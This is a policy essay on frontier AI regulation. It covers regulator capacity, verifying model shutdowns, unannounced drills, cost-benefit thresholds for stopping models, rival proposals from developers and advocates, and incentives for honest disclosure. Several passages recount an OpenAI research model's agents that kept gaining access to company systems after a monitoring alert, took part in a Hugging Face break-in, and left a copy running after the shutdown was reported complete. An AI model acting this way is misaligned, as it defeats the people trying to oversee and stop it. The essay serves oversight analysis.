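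The office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). If they all joined the evaluation unit, it would have 74 staff. Lawfare reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends more than twice as many, 160, for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also consult a panel of 60 independent scientists, though advisers cannot replace full-time investigators.

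The UK AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the predecessor of CAISI, the American institute. At $250,000 a year per employee, that would have paid for at most 40 people, with nothing left for computing. Neither institute can order a company to stop a model, so their staff help a government assess a danger but don't add to its power to act on it.

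Headcounts also leave out the cost of computing. METR's team spent up to a combined 18 working days on OpenAI's premises. The same attention to 80 incidents would take 1,440 working days, or about six and a half years for one person. At $400,000 per incident, the computing would cost $32 million, far more than the salaries. Most incidents would need less work than the Hugging Face attack, but a regulator with enough people could still run out of money to analyze what it collects.

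### Carrying out an order and reversing it

OpenAI's response is the best evidence of how hard it is to stop an internal model. By July 23, staff had reported that every use of the research model's family was shut down. On July 29, the company found another version still running and shut it down. If a regulator had ordered the shutdown, OpenAI would have wrongly confirmed that it was complete, even while trying to comply.

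Internal versions of a model may be spread across many experiments, so a good measure of how well a company carries out a shutdown is the share of running copies it has stopped by the time it reports that it has finished.

Speed matters at this stage too. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 p.m. UTC, but agents continued to gain access to the company's own systems until at least 4:50 p.m., almost five hours later. An order that took an official a day to approve would have come too late to prevent that.

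Regulators could also verify a shutdown by monitoring computer chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a worldwide halt to large training runs. It would ban runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need physical access at first.

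Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed an international agreement for a global halt. Their plan suggests a measure that is useful even to governments that reject a halt: the share of advanced chips whose location and use an authority can confirm. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They concede that the political will for an agreement does not exist and that better training methods could undermine it.

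An order is easier to reverse if the company keeps the weights. OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage instead of deleting them, so it can still study or restart the model. Customers and lost time are harder to recover. Anthropic's Fable 5 returned after 18 days, but with a filter that interrupted legitimate work more often. A measure of reversibility should count lasting changes like this as well as days offline.

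### Emergency exercises

Governments have begun to rehearse AI emergencies, mostly through discussion. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry to talk through an AI security incident. It held a second exercise that September and published a guide to sharing information in January 2025. Such meetings help people learn whom to call, but they cannot test whether a company can find and stop every copy of a model.

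In a 2025 paper for RAND, Michael Vermeer examined last-resort ways to counter an AI system that had spread across the world's computers, including shutting down the internet, and found serious problems with all of them. Stopping a model while it is still in a few known data centers would be much better.

Other industries test their emergency plans more thoroughly. US nuclear plants, for example, must hold a federally evaluated exercise every two years. An AI regulator could similarly choose a harmless model, order its developer without warning to stop it, and time the response. Before the developer restored the model, an inspector would search for copies that were still running. The inspector could also secretly plant signs of a fake incident to test whether the developer detects them.

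There appears to be no public record of a regulator running such a drill with a frontier model. Frequent drills would interrupt research, and a company that expected them might prepare for the drill rather than for a real emergency. Occasional unannounced drills would reduce both problems.

### When is a stop worth the risk of error?

Officials can stop a harmless model or fail to stop a dangerous one. Governments have intervened too rarely for anyone to calculate how often either mistake happens, but it is still possible to work out how much evidence officials should require before acting.

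Let H be the harm that a stop would prevent, C the loss from a needless stop, and p the probability that the harm would otherwise occur. The expected loss is p × H from waiting and (1 − p) × C from stopping. Stopping is better when p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C/(H + C). If H is 100 and C is 5, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8 percent.

Under these assumptions, officials should stop the model even if there is a 90 percent chance it is harmless. The earlier example of a three-day halt used the simpler threshold C/H because it counted the cost of every stop. The two formulas give almost the same answer when H is much larger than C.

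| Situation | H | C | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 100 | 5 | 4.8% |
| Developer expects less harm | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Regulator expects more harm | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Brief pause | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Order works only half the time | 100 | 5 | 9.5% |
| Risk of abuse adds 15 to the cost | 100 | 20 | 16.7% |

The decision can depend on whose estimates are used. If both sides put the probability at 10 percent, the regulator in the table would stop the model and the developer would not. More testing might not settle this, because they disagree about the size of the harm. A brief pause often would settle it, since both might accept one at that probability. Even with the developer's lower estimate of harm, a pause that cost 0.5 would be worthwhile if the probability were above about 2.4 percent.

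The same reasoning applies to the June 27 alert. Pausing one test for a day would have been a minor setback for OpenAI compared with a serious attack on another company. To justify a pause, OpenAI's staff therefore only had to think that the chance of an attack was more than very small.

Officials need stronger evidence to justify an order that may not work. If it works only half the time, and officials count the loss it causes whenever it prevents nothing, the threshold for issuing it doubles to 9.5 percent. If people have already widely copied an open-weight model, an order to its developer would prevent so little that it might never be worthwhile.

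The expected damage from political abuse belongs in C, and adding 15 to C raises the threshold to 16.7 percent. But an official who wants to stop a model for political reasons can also exaggerate p. If the true probability is 2 percent and the official claims 20 percent, the order passes even the higher threshold. Someone without an interest in the outcome therefore has to check the estimate. The formula also leaves out cases where a company gives in to a threat, because the official never has to issue an order.

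Regulators could measure their errors more easily if they recorded the probability that each alarm is real, including alarms they don't act on. If they assign 10 percent to each of 50 alarms, about five should prove real. If none do, the regulators are probably overestimating the risk. But when they successfully stop a model, nobody sees what it would have done, so they would have to judge those cases by testing the model offline and in isolation.

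## Which goal should come first?

Almost everyone in this debate wants some transparency, some safety rules and some power to intervene, but they disagree about which lawmakers should secure first. The order matters because whatever a first federal law on frontier AI leaves out may have to wait for years. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023 (Winter and Bullock, *Radical Optionality*, 2026).

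### Learn before binding

People who put transparency first think lawmakers do not yet know enough to write good rules. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to help officials and the public understand the risks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of a rule that would have become outdated is California's vetoed SB 1047. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, on the assumption that the most capable models would need the most training. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performed better largely because it spent longer reasoning before it answered. A small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend large sums on AI research,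 whatever kind of model they build.

SB 1047 also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying its leading system. The legislature would have had to pass a new law to change the threshold.

However, information is only useful if it covers the right things and someone acts on it. Winter and Bullock note that the state laws mostly require the kinds of documents that companies were already publishing. The July break-in at Hugging Face, probably the most instructive incident of the year, fell outside California's reporting duty. A transparency law can be as poorly targeted as a safety standard, though the mistake costs companies less.

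### Binding standards now

Anthropic favored transparency first until 2026. Its chief executive explains the change in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026). In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Early rules could have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported disclosure laws, expecting lawmakers to use the resulting evidence to write narrower rules later.

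By June he thought the evidence existed, above all in the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. He now wants regulation modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Models would have to pass technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards.

The main argument for binding standards is that disclosure requirements alone, like those in California's law, let each company define safety for itself. Amodei adds that careful companies cannot protect the public by themselves, warning in a November essay that "all it takes is the defection of one company" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

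The comparison with aircraft is weakest on testing, because developers understand their models much less well than engineers understand aircraft. A standard based on poor tests would block some harmless models and certify some dangerous ones. That is a good reason to revise the tests often, but it does not justify leaving the standard to the companies, since they rely on much the same tests.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

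OpenAI, Amodei's largest competitor, published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), eight days before his June essay. Amodei and OpenAI agree on testing but disagree on who should decide whether a model goes on sale.

| | OpenAI, June | Amodei, June | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests | By CAISI, before public release | By a government agency or authorized private testers | By a government agency, licensed private testers or both |
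| Who can block a release | Only the developer | The government, over four listed risks | The government, if the risk to the public is unacceptable |
| Internal models | Periodic assessments by certified outsiders | Not treated separately | The government could block training and internal use |

OpenAI's plan falls between transparency and binding standards. Developers would have to protect their weights, pay for a yearly compliance audit, and publish CAISI's findings along with their response. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block its release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

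That deadline protects companies from a slow agency, but it also lets Congress weaken mandatory testing by cutting CAISI's budget. OpenAI would reduce this danger by having Congress fund CAISI first and require tests only once the agency had enough expertise, which leaves the starting date open. The plan's incident reports would cover deployed models, so they might have missed what OpenAI's unreleased research model did at Hugging Face a month later.

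This plan clearly reflects OpenAI's interests. The company would keep the final say over its own products, and a federal law would override state laws on the same risks, including those that already bind OpenAI. But OpenAI also accepts audits and mandatory tests that it could have opposed, and it rejects blanket protection from liability for severe harm.

Amodei's proposals raise a different suspicion, that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this accusation. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. Noah (2026),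 in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

A company's commercial interests don't settle whether a proposal is good, and Anthropic has commercial reasons to oppose some proposals and support others. A power to block releases would first affect the most capable models, including some of Anthropic's. A limit on the speed of progress, which Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November, would suit a leading company better because competitors would find it harder to overtake.

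The bills a company promotes are better evidence of what it wants than its essays. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress this fall would require a court ruling before any suspension, which is a much narrower power than the one Amodei described in June. His November essay goes further than either, so the promised rewrite of the bill will be a useful test of what Anthropic wants.

### The power to stop first

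ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction, would put control first. Its proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would create three licenses. Developers would need the first to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Data centers would need the second if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which takes only about 100 Nvidia H100 processors. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need the third. Approval for it would be automatic unless they made the model significantly more capable.

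The regulator could also enforce outright bans, for example on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. It could revoke licenses, delete systems and seek criminal charges. A safety board could order models shut down.

The argument for this order is that some harms can't be undone. Fining a developer doesn't bring back people killed by an engineered disease, and no authority can recall model weights that thousands of people have copied. Officials who gain the power to act only after such a harm can't prevent it, however well informed they are. Licensing also produces information, because developers must supply evidence to get permission.

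But some of the bans would be hard to apply. ControlAI would forbid AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Amodei says models already write most of the code at major AI companies, so this rule would immediately outlaw the industry's normal way of working. Officials would also need a test for "general" intelligence, and experts do not agree on one. The emergency powers in the bills before Congress are narrower and so easier to apply, but they depend on officials noticing the danger in time.

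### Build capacity and keep options open

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, would have governments prepare to regulate before deciding how. Their argument has four assumptions:

1. AI may transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
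4. Building the institutions to provide it takes years.

They therefore argue that governments should avoid detailed rules for now and spend almost without limit on expertise, information and testing. They think this spending could be justified even if there were a 95 percent chance of wasting the money. They note that the UK's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much funding as CAISI, and think even that is far too little.

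Winter and Bullock's reporting rules would require very little work from companies. A rule proposed under President Biden would have required roughly five companies to send the Commerce Department an email every few months. Winter and Bullock would keep sensitive details confidential and publish the rest so that outside researchers could help analyze it. They would then add audits of both compliance and adequacy.

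They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic persuaded them that a government could use such powers to punish a company it dislikes. But Washington can already stretch older powers, as it showed in June, so leaving out new ones does not prevent abuse.

Time is the other difficulty. If a competent agency takes three years to build, and the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, that length will grow about a thousandfold before the agency is ready. This is a strong argument for starting now, as Winter and Bullock say, but it also means that a government that waits until it is ready may never catch up. A legislature can avoid part of the problem by creating a power now and setting strict conditions on its use, since officials do not have to use powers in the order they receive them.

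### Resilience instead of control

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that policy should center on controlling models. They expect AI to improve quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they argue that society needs to be able to withstand misuse. They call this resilience the most neglected part of the defense. Their view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

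In the hospital case, resilience would mean installing software fixes quickly, separating medical devices from office computers and rehearsing how to treat patients when the network is down. These measures work whether an attacker uses a closed model, an open model or no model at all, and they don't require agreement on which models are dangerous.

Kapoor and colleagues think that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. This result is compatible with METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, since a tool can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them.

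Slow institutions delay some of AI's disruption, but they also delay its benefits and hospitals' defenses, while attackers can act without waiting for institutional approval. The case for resilience is strongest for cyberattacks, where defenders can repair flaws. It is weaker for a new pathogen, because making and distributing a vaccine takes months. OpenAI's plan also includes investment in biodefense and cybersecurity, so the dispute is mainly over whether resilience can replace limits on the models.

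### Do strict rules discourage honesty?

Strict rules can give companies a reason to hide what they know. A developer that reports a dangerous result may lose a product, while one that stays silent may never be caught. It gains by concealing the result when

chance that disclosure triggers a restriction × loss from the restriction > chance of being caught × penalty.

Suppose the company in the hospital case thinks that reporting its test result would carry a 20 percent risk of a restriction costing it $500 million. The expected cost of disclosure is then $100 million. The table compares this with California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, and with the EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover for a company with a turnover of $30 billion.

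| Penalty | Chance of being caught | Expected penalty | Which is cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | $100,000 | Concealing, by a factor of 1,000 |
| $900 million | 10% | $90 million | Concealing, slightly |
| $900 million | 20% | $180 million | Disclosing |

Disclosure costs the company less than concealment if the larger fine applies and the chance of being caught exceeds about 11 percent. With the smaller fine, concealment costs less even if the company is certain to be caught. A state that combined California's penalties with a strong power to stop models would therefore be asking companies to act against their own interest.

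This calculation leaves out what happens to the model after the company is caught. If officials were then certain to restrict it, the company would lose another $500 million, bringing its total loss to $1.4 billion. In the second row, a 10 percent chance of that loss has an expected cost of $140 million, so disclosure would be cheaper there as well. In the first row, concealment would still be cheaper, at about $50 million compared with $100 million for disclosure.

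Officials can also lower the expected cost of disclosure. If a report led at most to a short pause costing $20 million, that expected cost would fall to $4 million, and even a modest chance of the larger fine would outweigh it. This is another argument for brief first orders. But a law that required only disclosure would not remove the problem, because a published test result can still drive away customers and lead to lawsuits.

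Companies don't decide by this formula alone. Some executives would report a danger because people might die, and concealing it can expose them to prosecution. The calculation is most useful for comparing laws, since it shows which ones depend on executives' good character.

### Testing less and promising less

A company that never runs a safety test has no results to disclose or conceal. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, for example, companies had to submit any safety data they held on a new chemical but generally did not have to produce any. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that only about 15 percent of the notices companies submitted for new chemicals included health or safety test data. Frontier AI developers have stronger reasons to test, since they need to know what their products can do, but those reasons are weaker for dangers that customers never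 see.

A company can also weaken the promises that others hold it to. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed it to stop developing a model if it could not put adequate protections in place before the model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

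The same revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promised more information, with sections on regular risk reports, outside review and a roadmap for improving safety. Anthropic thus offered the public more transparency but a weaker guarantee. The merit of that exchange depends on whether anyone can make the company act on what the reports reveal.

This episode is poor evidence that strict rules weaken promises. According to Firstpost, Anthropic said it acted because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. If that is true, a rule binding every developer would have made the pledge easier to keep. However, a company has an obvious reason to blame its rivals and the government. The timing also fits the less flattering explanation that Anthropic changed its pledge because California had made developers' published frameworks legally enforceable on January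 1, less than eight weeks earlier. Timing alone can't show that the law caused the change.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. Calling them all worthless goes too far. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model until January to improve its security and alignment. The company also now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones. But Anthropic chose these delays and can end them, which a binding rule would not allow.

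Frequent revision is a problem for auditors too. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy that took effect between February 24 and May 26. An annual auditor would have to check each decision against the version in effect that day. A legal minimum for every framework would help under either explanation of the February change, because a company could no longer reduce its duties by rewriting its framework.

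### Making it safer to tell the truth

Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

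The FAA responded with a program for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend them. Since 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected the reports and removed the names. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports, and controllers and manufacturers have used them to correct hazards. But because the reports are voluntary, they cannot show how common a hazard is or how many lives the program has saved.

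Frontier AI differs from aviation in two ways. A pilot who reports a mistake fears losing a license, while a developer that reports a dangerous model may lose its main product. Removing the name from a report protects one pilot among many thousands, but it would hardly disguise one of six companies. A comparable rule for AI could waive the fine for a developer that promptly reported a problem and fixed it, while leaving officials free to restrict the model. The waiver would encourage companies to report their own violations, but not dangers they had a strong commercial reason to hide.

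A similar FAA program for airlines shows what can go wrong. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor let it keep flying them before it had finished the inspections. The agency proposed a $10.2 million fine the next year, after two of its inspectors had taken the matter to Congress. Leniency for honest reports therefore needs to depend on the company stopping the dangerous activity, and someone independent of both the company and the regulator needs to be able to check that it has stopped.

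Separating the people who receive reports from those who punish could leave a danger unaddressed if the office that learns of it can't pass the information on. The separation should therefore end when a report describes an imminent threat to life. California partly separates the two roles. Its emergency services office receives incident reports and its attorney general brings the lawsuits, but a developer that reports an incident can still be sued over it.

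Requiring developers to test their systems addresses the problem of companies that prefer not to know what tests would show, and both OpenAI and Amodei support it. But a developer that must test can still test badly, so the requirement works only if someone else helps decide how hard the tests are. Amodei's embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, could notice when a company has made a test too easy. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators without waiting for a law.

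Whistleblowers raise the chance that the company gets caught. If 12 employees know about the hidden result, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11 percent. With the $900 million fine, that is just enough to make disclosure cheaper than hiding the result. In a 2010 study of fraud at large US companies, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees had exposed 17 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission.

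Winter and Bullock want federal protection for AI employees who report serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law. US railroad workers already have this protection when they report hazardous conditions. A federal law for AI employees would also cover the many who are excluded from California's narrower protection.

### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether strict rules reduce honesty. A serious incident at a large developer can require reports in both California and the EU, where the maximum fine is hundreds of times higher. After a few years, regulators could compare what the same companies told each authority about the same events. If companies consistently disclosed less to the EU, even after allowing for different definitions and deadlines, that would be good evidence that strict rules reduce honesty.

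Whether resilience can replace control is also partly a factual question. Researchers can measure how long hospitals take to install a fix and how long attackers with an AI model take to exploit the flaw. If attackers are usually faster, limits on models matter more. Ball and Ramakrishnan's dispute with those who favor computing thresholds would also be easier to settle if regulators recorded which dangerous models each kind of rule missed.

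Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose two officials accept that a model has a 2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and that withholding it would cost $30 billion. The expected damage is $20 billion, so one official would release the model. The other might withhold it to avoid a small chance of a very large loss, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. If the harm is human extinction, money is a poor measure of it, and the choice depends on how much weight the officials give to people who would otherwise be born.

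Which assumption to start from also depends largely on values. Winter and Bullock presume that new technology is beneficial, because most of it has been. ControlAI would require developers to show that a system is safe before they build or release it. History offers some support for Winter and Bullock's presumption, but we can't learn from it who should bear the loss if AI is an exception.

People also differ over whether they fear the power of companies or presidents more. This affects whether they would rather accept some risk that a company releases a dangerous model or some risk that a president abuses a power to stop models. Evidence about past abuses can change how likely people think each danger is, but not how much they mind being governed by a company or a president.

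Competition with China raises both kinds of question. How quickly Chinese developers would catch up if American ones slowed down is a question of fact, and Amodei thinks export controls and better security could preserve the American lead. How much extra danger is worth accepting to stay ahead is a value judgment. Someone who regards Chinese leadership in AI as a catastrophe will tolerate a faster and riskier pace than someone who regards it as a commercial loss.
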